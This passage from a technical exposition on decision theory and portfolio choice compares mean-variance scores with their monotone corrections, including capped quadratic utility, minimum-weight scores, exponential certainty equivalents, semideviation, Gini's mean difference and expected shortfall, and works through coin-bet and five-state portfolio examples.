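E[f] − (θ/2)(Var[f] + (c − E[f])²)

The best c would then be the mean of f, and the total would be U_θ(f). The flat part matters only if some payoff exceeds this mean by more than 1/θ, which is the condition for f to be outside G_θ.

### A coin bet by both routes

Suppose a fair coin pays x dollars on heads and nothing on tails, and θ is 0.1. Under the pessimistic route, let q be the probability of heads under Q. The Gini index is (1 − 2q)², and the agent minimises

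xq + 5(1 − 2q)²

Setting the slope to zero gives q = 1/2 − x/40, which is 0.25 for a prize of $10 and −0.75 for a prize of $50. At q = −0.75, the total is −6.25, which is the plain mean-variance score. But probabilities can't be negative, so for the $50 prize the agent has to stop at q = 0.

By the other route, the utility of a remainder is x − x²/20 up to $10 and 5 beyond that. For the $50 prize, as long as the remainder on heads is at least $10, the total is

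2.5 + 0.5c − 0.025c²

which is highest at c = 10.

| | Prize of $10 | Prize of $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst probability of heads | 0.25 | 0 |
| Expected payoff at that probability | 2.50 | 0 |
| Charge | 1.25 | 5.00 |
| Score from pessimism | 3.75 | 5.00 |
| Best sure part c | 5 | 10 |
| Remainder on tails or heads | −5 or 5 | −10 or 40 |
| Average utility of the remainder | −1.25 | −5.00 |
| Score from capped utility | 3.75 | 5.00 |

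The scores agree because the pessimist's weights are the capped-utility agent's marginal utilities. At the best c, the average marginal utility of the remainder must be 1, or the agent could do better by spending slightly more or less. Marginal utility is 1 − θ(f − c) below the bliss point and zero above it. With κ = c + 1/θ, this equals θ(κ − f)⁺, the same weights as before. For the $50 prize, the weights are 2 on tails and 0 on heads, so the pessimist treats tails as certain. The capped-utility agent still thinks the coin is fair, but values an extra dollar at 2 after tails and at nothing after heads.

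Capped quadratic utility with a fixed c would be an ordinary expected utility and so would satisfy the independence axiom. V_θ violates the axiom because the agent chooses a new c for each prospect. For the sure $15 and the equally good 80% chance of $25, the best values of c are 15 and 20. If a coin toss decides between the two prospects, the agent has to pick c before the toss. The best choice is then 17.50, which is 2.50 away from the best value for either prospect. At θ = 0.1 this error costs 0.05 × 2.50², or about 31 cents, which is the amount the agent would pay to avoid the toss.

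### Why the order of repairs doesn't matter

*On the computation of optimal monotone mean-variance portfolios via truncated quadratic utility* (2012) describes the connection between the two approaches as "surprising". Černý later found a short explanation that starts from expected quadratic utility. Suppose the agent can set aside a sure amount c and give away part of the payoff. Setting aside the best c turns expected quadratic utility into U_θ, and allowing gifts as well turns U_θ into V_θ. If the agent makes the gifts first, they give away whatever lies beyond the bliss point, which turns the quadratic utility into the capped one. Setting aside the best c then gives V_θ again, because both orders reach the best combination of a gift and a sure amount.

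The capped form is also easier to compute because it requires searching for a single number c rather than through all possible probabilities. Once c is fixed, choosing a portfolio is a standard expected-utility problem.

### The equality for other penalties

Entropy and the Gini index are two of many possible charges. Let φ(y) be the charge for giving a state the weight y. It determines a utility function:

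u(x) = min over y of {xy + φ(y)}

In July 2026, Černý and colleagues proved that pessimism with the charge φ and the best split with the utility u always give the same score:

max over c of {c + E[u(f − c)]} = min over Y of {E[fY] + E[φ(Y)]}

where the weights Y average 1. (In general, "max" and "min" mean values that the two sides can approach but may not reach.) The charge need only be convex and satisfy a mild continuity condition. The payoff may be unbounded, provided that for at least one c the bad outcomes do not make the expected utility minus infinity. Ben-Tal and Teboulle had proved the equality in 2007 for bounded payoffs and for charges that rule out negative weights. The new theorem also covers charges that allow them, so it includes the plain mean-variance score.

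| Charge φ(y) | Weights allowed | Utility u(x) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (y − 1)²/(2θ) | Any | x − (θ/2)x² | U_θ |
| (y − 1)²/(2θ) | Zero or more | The same, flat beyond 1/θ | V_θ |
| (y log y − y + 1)/θ | Zero or more | (1 − e^(−θx))/θ | −(1/θ)log E[e^(−θf)] |

Half of the proof follows directly from the definition of u, which makes the utility of f − c at most (f − c)Y + φ(Y) for every weight Y. Averaging over the states and adding c shows that no split can score more than any pessimistic total. To prove equality, one normally uses the marginal utilities at the best c as weights. For some extreme combinations of payoff and utility, however, these average less than 1. The agent would like a larger c, but any increase would make expected utility minus infinity. Černý and colleagues therefore lower wealth by a tiny amount in some states, which raises the average marginal utility to 1 and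 hardly changes the score. In such cases no set of weights reaches the minimum, though some come arbitrarily close.

They also extend the idea of a domain of monotonicity to utility functions that use another power in place of the square. The original score equals its monotone correction if and only if no payoff exceeds the bliss point after the best sure part is subtracted. For the square, the best sure part is the mean, which gives the simple definition of G_θ. For a fourth power, it also depends on the payoff's third moment, and there is no comparably simple condition.

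Another of their results gives the charge a meaning that requires no pessimism. Suppose an agent believes P but can bet on any state at prices set by Q. The most betting can add to the agent's V_θ is (1/2θ)C(Q‖P). For example, suppose a bookmaker sells tickets for 25 cents that each pay a dollar if a fair coin lands heads. At θ = 0.1, the agent does best by buying ten tickets, which win $7.50 or lose $2.50 and add 1.25 to V_θ. This equals the charge for believing that heads has a probability of 0.25.

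At these prices, an agent who holds f could keep it, or sell it for E^Q[f] and bet with the proceeds. V_θ(f) therefore cannot exceed E^Q[f] plus the charge, and the worst-case Q gives the prices at which trading would not help the holder of f. For the prospect that pays 1, 2, 3 or 4 dollars at θ = 2, a dollar in the first state costs 75 cents and a dollar in the second costs 25 cents. Dollars in the third and fourth states are free, and taking any number of them would leave the agent's score at 1.625.

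## Gains above the cap and the strictly monotone version

An agent who uses V_θ never ranks a dominated prospect above the one that dominates it, but may rank the two equally. At θ = 2, f (which pays 1, 2, 3 or 4 dollars) and g (1, 2, 3 or 5) both score 1.625, because the cap is $2.50 and they differ only above it. The score would still be 1.625 if the fourth payoff were a million dollars. V_θ is therefore monotone but not strictly monotone. Such ties arise exactly when every improvement falls in a state that already pays the cap or more, so an extra cent in any state below the cap raises the score.

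An investor who uses V_θ does not mind losing whatever the portfolio pays above the cap. Wang and Chen object that this indifference does not hold up when the same choice is made many times. *Time-consistent portfolio selection with monotone mean-variance preferences* (Wang, Chen and Liu, 2025) restates the argument. Every rational person offered f or g takes g, so a large group of rational people would all choose g, as would one person facing the choice many times. V_θ ranks f and g equally, so it gives no reason to expect this. Agents who broke the tie by tossing a coin would take f half the time and lose an average of 12.5 cents per choice.

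### Breaking the tie with a second criterion

A defender of V_θ can answer that an agent who is indifferent between f and g need not choose f. The agent could break ties by a second criterion, such as the higher mean. If g dominates f, then V_θ(g) is at least V_θ(f), and if the two are equal, g has the higher mean, so the agent always chooses g. This rule also ranks all prospects in a single order, so a trader cannot lead the agent through a cycle of trades, as one could when the agent discarded dominated prospects before applying U_θ.

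The second criterion no longer helps once the larger gain has a cost. If g costs a cent in every state, it scores 1.615, so the agent takes f without comparing the means. The agent would also refuse to pay a thousandth of a cent in every state to raise the fourth payoff from 4 dollars to a million. This does not violate dominance, since f pays slightly more in the other three states, but the agent gives up a 25% chance of a million dollars to save a thousandth of a cent. The tie remains only if the cost comes out of the gain itself. If the cent is due only in the fourth state, both prospects score 1.625 and the agent takes g for its higher mean.

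Some of this reluctance is ordinary caution. The agent with exponential utility and the same θ would pay only about 0.09 cents to have g instead of f, and about 0.1 cents for the million, but an agent with V_θ and a tie-breaking rule would pay nothing for either. Funds charge fees and options have prices, so an investor will face small costs more often than exact ties.

### A minimum weight for every state

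Wang and Chen change the score itself. In the worst-case formula for V_θ, a state's weight can fall to zero, and extra money there then counts for nothing. They require every weight to be at least ζ:

V_θ,ζ(f) = min over Y ≥ ζ of {E[fY] + (1/2θ)Var[Y]}

where the weights Y average 1 as before. With ζ = 0 this is V_θ, and with no lower limit it is U_θ. A pessimist who uses the new score never treats a state as less than ζ times as likely as it is under the reference probabilities.

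The proof that extra money always counts is short. Suppose g pays h dollars more than f in a state of probability p. For any permitted weights, the total for g exceeds the total for f by phY, where Y is that state's weight, and this is at least ζph. Take the weights that give g its lowest total. With the same weights, the total for f is lower by at least ζph, and the score of f can be no higher than that total. Hence

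V_θ,ζ(g) ≥ V_θ,ζ(f) + ζph

The minimum weight, ζ, may differ from state to state. Wang and colleagues let it lie anywhere between 0 and 1, provided that its average is below 1. If ζ were 1 in every state, every weight would have to be 1, because the weights average 1, and the score would be the plain mean.

When ζ is the same in every state, the weights consist of a fixed part ζ and a free part, which has the same form as in V_θ. Separating the two gives

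V_θ,ζ(f) = ζE[f] + (1 − ζ)V_θ/(1−ζ)(f)

The score is thus a weighted average of the mean and a monotone mean-variance score with a higher aversion to variance. It is still concave and cash-invariant because both parts are. Its values for the four-state prospects at θ = 2 are as follows.

| Minimum weight ζ | Score of f | Score of g | Most the agent would pay for g instead of f |
|---|---|---|---|
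| 0 | 1.6250 | 1.6250 | Nothing |
| 0.1 | 1.6775 | 1.7025 | 2.5 cents |
| 0.5 | 1.9375 | 2.0625 | 12.5 cents |

The definition by gifts also carries over. Suppose that, instead of giving money away for nothing, the agent adds ζ to the score for each expected dollar they hand over:

V_θ,ζ(f) = sup {U_θ(f − D) + ζE[D]}, over all D ≥ 0

At θ = 2 and ζ = 0.5, the holder of f does best by cutting the payoffs to 1, 2, 2 and 2. The reduced payoffs have a mean-variance score of 1.5625. The cut removes 75 cents on average, which adds 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, for a total of 1.9375.

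V_θ,ζ is therefore the smallest score that is nowhere below U_θ and that rises by at least ζ for each expected extra dollar. The proof is the same as for V_θ, with the added term ζE[D].

However, no score is the smallest strictly monotone one above U_θ. Any such score W would be at least V_θ everywhere, and higher somewhere because V_θ is not strictly monotone. The average of W and V_θ would then also be strictly monotone, but smaller than W. Maccheroni and colleagues could single out V_θ as the least change that makes the score monotone, but anyone who also wants strictness has to choose how much to add.

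### The coin under three scores

Wang and Chen illustrate the difference with a fair coin that pays x dollars on heads and nothing on tails, at θ = 2 and ζ = 1/2. Let q be the probability of heads in the pessimist's calculation, which minimises

xq + (1 − 2q)²/4

Without any restriction, the best q is (1 − x)/2, which reaches zero at x = 1. From there U_θ falls and V_θ stays at 1/4. With a minimum weight of 1/2, the probability of heads cannot fall below 1/4, and q reaches this limit at x = 1/2. From there on the score is

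x/4 + 1/16

| Prize x | U_θ | V_θ | V_θ,ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.3125 |
| 2 | 0.0000 | 0.2500 | 0.5625 |
| 4 | −2.0000 | 0.2500 | 1.0625 |
| 10 | −20.0000 | 0.2500 | 2.5625 |

The graph of U_θ is an upside-down parabola. Wang and colleagues describe the monotone score as flattening the right half of the parabola into a horizontal line, and the strictly monotone score as tilting that line upwards. The tilted line has to start further left, at the point where the parabola's slope has fallen to 1/4.

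### Agreement with mean-variance

The coin with a prize of 1 dollar belongs to G_θ, since its best outcome is 1/θ above its mean. U_θ and V_θ both value it at 25 cents, but the strictly monotone score values it at 31.25 cents. With a constant ζ, the new score equals U_θ only if no payoff exceeds the mean by more than

(1 − ζ)/θ

For the coin at ζ = 1/2, this limit is 25 cents instead of 50. Beyond it, the marginal value of money under U_θ is below ζ, so the new score cannot match U_θ. Some mismatch within G_θ is unavoidable, because V_θ is the only concave and monotone score that agrees with U_θ throughout G_θ.

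The disagreement within G_θ is small if ζ is small. For a prospect in G_θ, the marginal values of money are never negative, so moving each of them a fraction ζ of the way towards 1 gives weights that the new score permits. Using these weights in the formula shows that the gap cannot exceed

ζ²(θ/2)Var[f]

This is the variance penalty multiplied by ζ². The coin with a prize of 1 dollar reaches this limit, since its penalty is 0.25 and a quarter of that is 0.0625. At ζ = 0.02, the gap is at most 0.04% of the penalty, while each expected dollar above the cap still counts for two cents. So, at least for someone who uses V_θ because it agrees with mean-variance on G_θ, a small ζ makes extra gains count with little loss of that agreement.

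For very large gains, even a small ζ changes the score a great deal. When θ = 2, a free toss of a fair coin for a million dollars is worth 25 cents under V_θ. With ζ = 0.02, it is worth slightly over $10,000. The St Petersburg gamble has a finite score under V_θ but an infinite score for any constant ζ above zero. These values arise because the score includes ζ times the mean, so an agent who wants every extra dollar to count at a fixed minimum rate has to accept them.

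### A one-period portfolio

Wang and Chen test the new score on the five-state investment example of Maccheroni and colleagues, with θ = 10, a safe return of 1 and a risky asset that returns between 0.97 and 1.05. They raise the return in the fifth and best state, which has a probability of 0.1, and track the fraction α of wealth that the investor puts into the risky asset.

At the best α, the asset's excess return has an average of zero under the worst-case weights, because otherwise buying slightly more or less would raise the score. Once one knows which states have the minimum weight, this condition and the requirement that the weights average 1 are two linear equations. With ζ = 0.02, only the fifth state reaches the minimum, and it does so when its return is about 1.0636. Up to that point, the best fraction is the mean-variance one. Beyond it, with R₅ for the return in the fifth state,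 the equations give

α = [0.998 + 0.36(R₅ − 1)]/0.544

The table gives the solutions for several values of R₅.

| Return in state 5 | Best α under U_θ | Best α under V_θ | Best α with ζ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 2.083 | 2.083 | 2.083 |
| 1.06 | 1.933 | 1.933 | 1.933 |
| 1.07 | 1.775 | 1.838 | 1.881 |
| 1.10 | 1.357 | 1.838 | 1.901 |
| 1.20 | 0.675 | 1.838 | 1.967 |
| 1.50 | 0.247 | 1.838 | 2.165 |

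The mean-variance investor keeps selling as the asset improves. Under V_θ, the investor stops selling at a return of 1.066 and does not trade as the return rises further. Under the strictly monotone score, the investor stops selling at 1.0636, where α is 1.8766, and then buys slowly as the return rises. α falls continuously from 2.0833 to 1.8766 under Wang and Chen's formulas, although Wang and Chen describe a sudden jump to 1.8766 near this return.

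All three investors hold less of the asset at 1.07 than at 1.05. Strict monotonicity ensures that an investor's best attainable score rises whenever the asset improves in this way, but not that the investor buys more of it. An investor can benefit from a better asset by holding less of it and taking less risk in the other states.

### Choosing ζ

Wang and colleagues describe ζ as "actively chosen", so the theory does not determine it. One way to choose it is to ask how much the agent would pay for an extra dollar in a state whose payoff is already far above the cap. If the state has a probability of 10% and the agent would pay one cent, ζ is 0.1. Someone with square-root utility would pay less the higher the original payoff was, a pattern that no constant ζ can reproduce.

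The available investments also limit the choice, because if ζ is too high, no best portfolio exists. For a very large holding of a single risky asset, the worst-case weights equal ζ in every state except the worst, which receives all the remaining weight. If m is the asset's mean excess return and L its largest loss relative to the safe return, each further dollar in the asset then changes the score by

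ζm − (1 − ζ)L

If this is positive, the investor always gains by borrowing more. When the asset in the example returns 1.10 in the fifth state, m is 0.015 and L is 0.03, so ζ must be less than two thirds for a best holding to exist. The best holding grows quickly as ζ approaches this limit, from 2.15 times the investor's wealth at ζ = 0.1 to 4.57 times at 0.5 and 8.75 times at 0.6.

The limit is lower if the investor can bet on individual states. The bookmaker's 25-cent ticket pays a dollar if a fair coin lands heads. Each ticket adds at least 50ζ cents to the score before its price is subtracted. If ζ is above 1/2, this is always more than 25 cents, so the agent never stops buying and no best choice exists. For any ζ below 1/2, with θ = 0.1, the agent buys ten tickets, the same number as under U_θ or V_θ.

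The same problem arises in standard models of continuous trading, where the three scores often lead to the same strategy. In these models, the price of a dollar paid in a given state, divided by that state's probability, can be arbitrarily close to zero. Any constant minimum weight ζ above zero would exceed this ratio in some states, and the investor would buy payoffs there without limit. The minimum weight must therefore vary by state and stay below the ratio, so the investor cannot choose it without knowing market prices.

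## Corrections that keep other features of mean-variance

V_θ keeps the mean-variance score of every prospect in G_θ, while the minimum-weight version gives up some of that agreement so that extra gains always raise the score. Someone who values mean-variance for another reason, such as its handling of unrelated risks, may prefer a different correction.

### Adding up over independent prospects

Two prospects are independent if learning what one pays gives no information about what the other pays. Their variances then add up, and so do their mean-variance scores:

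U_θ(f + g) = U_θ(f) + U_θ(g)

At θ = 0.1, a free coin toss for $20 scores 5, and two separate tosses score 10 together. The agent can therefore decide about each unrelated risk without considering the others.

Additivity comes close to defining mean-variance. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, prove that a score must be the mean minus a constant times the variance if it is additive in this sense, gives a sure amount its own value and never rises when payoffs spread out around the same mean. Their theorem covers prospects whose moments are all finite, and Whitmeyer (2026), in *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics*, extends it to all prospects with finite variance. Both results require the score to be finite even when payoffs have fat tails.

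V_θ is not additive. Two independent tosses for $20 pay 0, 20 or 40 dollars with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. At θ = 0.1 each toss belongs to G_θ, but the pair does not, because its best outcome is $20 above the mean and the limit is $10. The equation for the cap is

κ/4 + (κ − 20)/2 = 10

so κ is $26.67, and V_θ scores the pair at 11.67 instead of 10. No other monotone score that agrees with U_θ on G_θ can be additive either. It has to score each toss at 5, and it has to score the pair at 11.67 or more because V_θ is the lowest such score. Anyone who wants a monotone score must therefore give up either additivity or the mean-variance scores on G_θ.

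The discrepancy can be very large. One free toss for a million dollars is worth $5 under V_θ, but ten independent tosses are worth $5,115. The score depends mainly on the chance of winning nothing, which falls from 1/2 to 1/1,024. The V_θ score of two independent prospects together is always at least the sum of their separate scores, because the holder can cap each prospect's payoff separately and the scores of the capped prospects add up.

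### Separate choices that combine badly

*Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) describes a bank where a trader chooses between two futures contracts and an administrator chooses between two insurance policies for the building. The risks are unrelated, so the bank might hope that the trader and the administrator need not consult each other. Suppose instead that both use V_θ with θ = 0.1 to choose among independent tosses for $50.

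| | Takes | Score | Turns down | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader | Two tosses | 15.00 | One toss and a sure $9 | 14.00 |
| Administrator | A sure $5.50 | 5.50 | One toss | 5.00 |
| Bank as a whole | Two tosses and $5.50 | | Two tosses and $9 | |

The bank ends up with the same chances on the tosses and $3.50 less in cash. Each employee has a monotone preference, yet their combined choice is first-order dominated by the combination they turned down. The same thing can happen to one person who makes the two decisions separately.

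Mu and colleagues prove that the employees' independent choices never combine into a dominated total if and only if both use the same monotone and additive score. They assume that each employee always prefers an extra sure amount and that small changes in payoffs do not overturn a strict preference.

### Which scores are monotone and additive

One such score is the exponential certainty equivalent,

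C_θ(f) = −(1/θ)log E[e^(−θf)]

This is the sure sum that the agent with exponential utility considers as good as f. It is strictly monotone, and it is additive for independent prospects because the average of e^(−θf)e^(−θg) is then the product of the two averages, which the logarithm turns into a sum. At θ = 0.1, ten free tosses for a million dollars each are worth $69.31, ten times the $6.93 for a single toss.

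Mu and colleagues consider scores for bounded prospects that depend only on the probabilities of the payoffs and give a sure amount its own value. They show that such a score is monotone and additive if and only if it is a weighted average of C_θ over different values of θ. These values can include zero, where C_θ is the mean, infinity, where it is the worst payoff, and negative numbers, for which the agent likes risk. The score never exceeds the prospect's mean if and only if negative values of θ have no weight.

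The proof uses the fact that adding an independent risk to two gambles can make one dominate the other when neither did before. Let X pay a dollar with probability 1/3 and nothing otherwise, and let Y be spread evenly between a loss of 60 cents and a gain of 40 cents. Neither dominates the other, since only X can pay more than 40 cents but Y is more likely to make a gain (40% against 33%). If we add to each an independent coin toss that wins or loses 20 cents, X with the toss first-order dominates Y with the toss. A monotone and additive score must then rank X at least as high as Y, because the toss adds the same amount to both scores.

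Mu and colleagues prove that if C_θ is higher for X than for Y at every θ, including the two infinite values, then some bounded, independent risk has this effect. Any monotone and additive score must therefore also be higher for X in that case. Together with additivity, this implies that the score is a weighted average of the exponential scores.

Additivity and monotonicity alone do not determine the weights. If the agent's preferences must also satisfy the independence axiom of expected utility, all the weight must be on a single θ.

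### How close the exponential score is to mean-variance

Expanding the logarithm in powers of θ gives

C_θ(f) = E[f] − (θ/2)Var[f] + (θ²/6)E[(f − E[f])³] − …

The first two terms are U_θ. Halving all the payoffs of a prospect reduces the third term to an eighth of its size, so the two scores are nearly equal for small risks. For a normal payoff, every term after the second is zero, so the two scores agree. The third term is positive when the distribution has a long upper tail and negative when it has a long lower one.

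| Prospect, at θ = 0.1 | U_θ | With the third term | C_θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean $10, standard deviation $10 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 10% chance of gaining $10 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 10% chance of losing $10 | −1.45 | −1.57 | −1.59 |
| 10% chance of gaining $100 | −35.00 | 85.00 | 1.05 |

The exponential score is lower than U_θ for the chance of a loss, but V_θ is never lower than U_θ. The last row shows that the expansion is useless for gains that are large compared with 1/θ, although the exponential score remains sensible.

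Many averages of exponential scores match mean-variance equally well in this sense. For example, half the mean plus half of C_0.2 has an average θ of 0.1, so it also equals U_0.1 for normal payoffs and has the same first two terms for other prospects. But it values a free toss for a million dollars at slightly over $250,000. An agent who finds $6.93 too little for that toss can therefore value it more highly without losing additivity, monotonicity or the agreement with mean-variance for normal payoffs.

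A more serious limitation is that C_θ can be minus infinity for fat-tailed prospects, even those with finite moments of every order. This happens when the probability of a loss falls so slowly as the loss grows that the average of e^(−θf) is infinite. Pomatto and colleagues prove that the mean is the only monotone and additive score that is finite for all prospects with finite moments of every order.

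Pomatto and colleagues prove this by adding another unrelated risk. Suppose someone can take or refuse an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10. The paper constructs a background risk, with a standard deviation of $3,525, that makes taking this gamble first-order dominate refusing it. The background risk is a mixture of a normal distribution, which gets 99% of the weight, and a fat-tailed one. Anyone who bears it and respects dominance must take the gamble. An additive score must then rank the gamble at least as high as nothing, even for someone without the background risk. A suitable background risk exists for any two prospects with different means, so such a score can never favor the prospect with the lower mean, however much safer it is.

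### Penalising only bad deviations

Variance counts good surprises as risk, so an obvious remedy is to stop counting them. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (1999), in *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models*, note that Markowitz himself suggested this in 1959. The semivariance is the average squared shortfall below the mean, with payoffs above the mean counting as zero. The score becomes

E[f] − (θ/2)E[((E[f] − f)⁺)²]

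This score still violates dominance. At θ = 2, the prospect that pays 1, 2, 3 or 4 dollars scores 1.875, and the one that pays 1, 2, 3 or 5 dollars scores 1.844. The extra dollar raises the mean by 25 cents, so the payoffs of 1 and 2 dollars are further below it.

For a free chance p of a gain x, the agent falls short of the mean by px dollars whenever the gain does not come. The score is

px − (θ/2)(1 − p)p²x²

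It peaks at x = 1/(θp(1 − p)) and is negative once x exceeds 2/(θp(1 − p)).

| Chance p, at θ = 0.1 | Refuses above, with variance | Refuses above, with semivariance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20.20 | $2,020.20 |
| 10% | $22.22 | $222.22 |
| 50% | $40.00 | $80.00 |
| 90% | $200.00 | $222.22 |

The change helps most with unlikely gains. Part of the improvement comes only from a lighter penalty, since the semivariance of a symmetric prospect is half its variance. If the agent doubles θ to compensate, the limits in the last column halve. The agent then refuses a 50% chance of more than $40, the same limit as with variance, and a 90% chance of more than $111, a worse limit than with variance.

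The general condition for a reversal is simple. Let δ be the average shortfall below the mean. In any state that pays at least the mean, the marginal value of money is

1 − θδ

An extra cent there lowers the score whenever δ exceeds 1/θ. How far the payoff in that state exceeds the mean does not matter.

### Measuring shortfalls from a fixed target

The reversal disappears if the target stays put. Let t be a fixed sum, such as zero or the amount a pension fund owes, and let the score be

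E[f] − (θ/2)E[((t − f)⁺)²]

The marginal value of money is now 1 + θ(t − f(s))⁺, which is at least 1, so every extra cent raises the score. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński credit R. B. Porter with showing in 1974 that a fixed target makes semivariance consistent with stochastic dominance. They credit Peter Fishburn with extending the result in 1977 to other penalties on outcomes below a target.

This score is the expected value of a utility function that is linear above t and bends downwards below it. It therefore satisfies the independence axiom as well, but it is not cash-invariant. With a target of zero and θ = 0.1, an even chance of winning or losing $20 scores −10. Adding a sure $20 leaves no outcome below the target and raises the score to 20, an increase of 30. The agent also needs a reason for choosing one target over another. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński argue that a rule that measures reward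 by the mean should count every outcome below the mean as risk.

### Semideviation and Gini's mean difference

A rule whose target moves with the mean can still respect dominance if the penalty does not grow with the square of the shortfall. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński prove that the mean minus λ times either the standard semideviation (the square root of the semivariance) or the absolute semideviation δ respects dominance for any λ up to 1.

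The marginal value of money shows why. With the absolute semideviation, the marginal value in a state that pays at least the mean is

1 − λP(f < E[f])

The probability that a payoff is below its own mean is less than 1, so the marginal value in a state above the mean is positive when λ is at most 1. With the standard semideviation s, that marginal value is 1 − λδ/s, which is also positive because δ is smaller than s for an uncertain prospect. Extra money is worth more in states below the mean, since it also reduces a shortfall. *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models* (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, 2001) extends the result to semideviations that use higher powers, and shows that the dominant prospect scores strictly higher whenever it has a higher mean.

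The limit on λ cannot be relaxed. For a free chance, the score with the standard semideviation is

px(1 − λ√(1 − p))

With λ = 1.1, this is negative for any chance below about 17%, whatever the size of the gain.

Gini's mean difference is the average absolute difference between two independent draws from the same prospect. Shlomo Yitzhaki showed in 1982 that the mean minus λ times half of this difference also respects dominance for λ up to 1. The smaller of two numbers equals their average minus half the distance between them, so at λ = 1 the score is the average of the worse of two independent draws. Raising a payoff cannot lower the worse draw, so it cannot lower the score. The prospect that pays 1, 2, 3 or 4 dollars scores 1.875, and the one that pays 1, 2, 3 or 5 scores 1.9375. Shalit and Yitzhaki (1982) recommend the measure in *Mean-Gini, Portfolio Theory, and the Pricing of Risky Assets*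 because it combines the simplicity of mean-variance with "the efficiency of stochastic dominance".

The semideviation and Gini scores are cash-invariant, but unlike mean-variance, they give no best size for an investment, because doubling a position doubles both its mean excess return and its penalty. The risky asset that returns between 0.97 and 1.05 has a mean excess return of 0.01, an absolute semideviation of 0.008 and a standard semideviation of about 0.0155. With λ = 1, an investor using the absolute semideviation would borrow without limit to buy the asset, while one using the standard semideviation would buy none.

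A theorem in *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* suggests a way around this. It covers rules that combine the mean with a deviation measure that doubles when the prospect doubles, as the standard semideviation s does. Such a rule is monotone and cash-invariant if and only if it equals the mean minus a rising function of the deviation whose slope never exceeds a certain limit, which is 1 for s. The penalty can therefore be (θ/2)s², as with semivariance, until s reaches 1/θ, and then rise in a straight line with a slope of 1.

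For a free coin toss at θ = 0.1, the straight part begins at a prize of $28.28, and each further dollar of prize adds about 15 cents to the score. With θ = 10, the investor now has a best holding of the risky asset, about 4.17 times their wealth. This is twice the mean-variance holding because the asset's returns are symmetric, so the semivariance is half the variance.

### Expected shortfall and coherent risk measures

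Banks and insurers often use expected shortfall, the average result in the worst cases, which make up a fixed share of all cases. Written so that higher is better, it is monotone and cash-invariant, but it ignores improvements outside the worst cases. If it averages the worst half of cases, a prospect that pays 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability scores 1.50, and so does one that pays 1, 2, 3 or 5.

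Expected shortfall is a coherent risk measure, which Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) define in *Coherent Measures of Risk* as a measure with four properties. In terms of scores, these are monotonicity, cash invariance, proportionality (the score grows in proportion to the prospect), and a score for two prospects together that is never below the sum of their separate scores. The mean-variance score fails monotonicity and proportionality. V_θ and C_θ satisfy monotonicity but not proportionality, so they can give an investment a best size. The semideviation and Gini scores with λ up to 1 have all four properties.

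*A Note on the Swiss Solvency Test Risk Measure* gives an example in which a regulatory measure used to set insurers' capital violates monotonicity. The paper proposes replacing the measure with the greatest coherent risk measure that is nowhere above the original. This resembles the construction of V_θ, except that the replacement must satisfy all four properties of coherence.

A coherent risk measure can fail to limit how much an investor borrows. Suppose a leveraged position in a risky bond gains $5 with probability 99% and loses $10 otherwise. The worst 5% of cases include the loss but still average a gain of $2. If the position were a thousand times as large, they would average a gain of $2,000, so no limit on expected shortfall at the 5% level would stop the investor from borrowing more. Baggiani, Herdegen and Khan (2025), in *The Interplay between Utility and Risk in Portfolio Selection*,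 show that someone who maximises expected wealth under such a limit may have no best portfolio, even in a market without riskless profits. Under a limit based on the exponential score, a best portfolio always exists, because the score of any position that can lose money eventually becomes negative as the position grows.

In the table, 0 < λ ≤ 1, ζ is a positive constant, and expected shortfall covers only some of the cases.

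| Score | Monotone | Strictly monotone | Cash-invariant | Additive over independent prospects | Equal to U_θ on G_θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance, U_θ | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monotone mean-variance, V_θ | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minimum-weight version, V_θ,ζ | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Exponential certainty equivalent, C_θ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mean minus (θ/2) × semivariance | No | No | Yes | No | No |
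| The same with a fixed target | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mean minus λ × semideviation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mean minus λ × half of Gini's mean difference | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Expected shortfall | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

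## One-period portfolios and asset prices

The choice between f and g is artificial, but the same correction can change what an ordinary investor buys. Suppose an investor divides a dollar between a safe asset and a risky one. If Markowitz's best portfolio never pays more than 1/θ above its mean, it is also the best portfolio under V_θ. If it pays more than that in some state, an investor who uses V_θ divides the dollar differently, and a market of such investors would settle at different prices.

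### The monotone portfolio rule

As before, an investor who puts a fraction α into the risky asset ends with wealth W = R + α(X − R). Under V_θ, the marginal value of money in each state is θ(κ − W)⁺, which is zero wherever wealth exceeds the cap κ. At the best α, the excess return X − R has an average of zero when weighted by these values:

E[θ(κ − W)⁺(X − R)] = 0

States with wealth above the cap contribute nothing to this average. Maccheroni and colleagues rearrange the condition into a formula that looks like Markowitz's:

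α* = E[X − R | W ≤ κ] / (θ P(W ≤ κ) Var[X | W ≤ κ])

The bar means "given that", so the mean and variance are calculated only over the states in which wealth stays at or below κ. The formula also divides by the probability of those states. If wealth never exceeds κ, that probability is 1 and the formula reduces to Markowitz's. With several risky assets, the mean becomes a vector and the variance a covariance matrix.

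The cap depends on wealth, which depends on α, and α in turn depends on the cap. The investor therefore has to solve the formula together with the equation for κ, under which wealth falls short of the cap by 1/θ on average. With few states, one can guess in which states wealth exceeds the cap, solve for α and κ, and check the guess.

In the five-state example, θ is 10, the safe return is 1 and the risky asset returns between 0.97 and 1.05. If the highest return rises to 1.10, only the fifth state ends above the cap.

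| | All five states | States with wealth up to κ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 | 0.9 |
| Mean excess return | 0.0150 | 0.0056 |
| Variance of the return | 0.001105 | 0.000336 |
| Best holding α | 1.357 | 1.838 |

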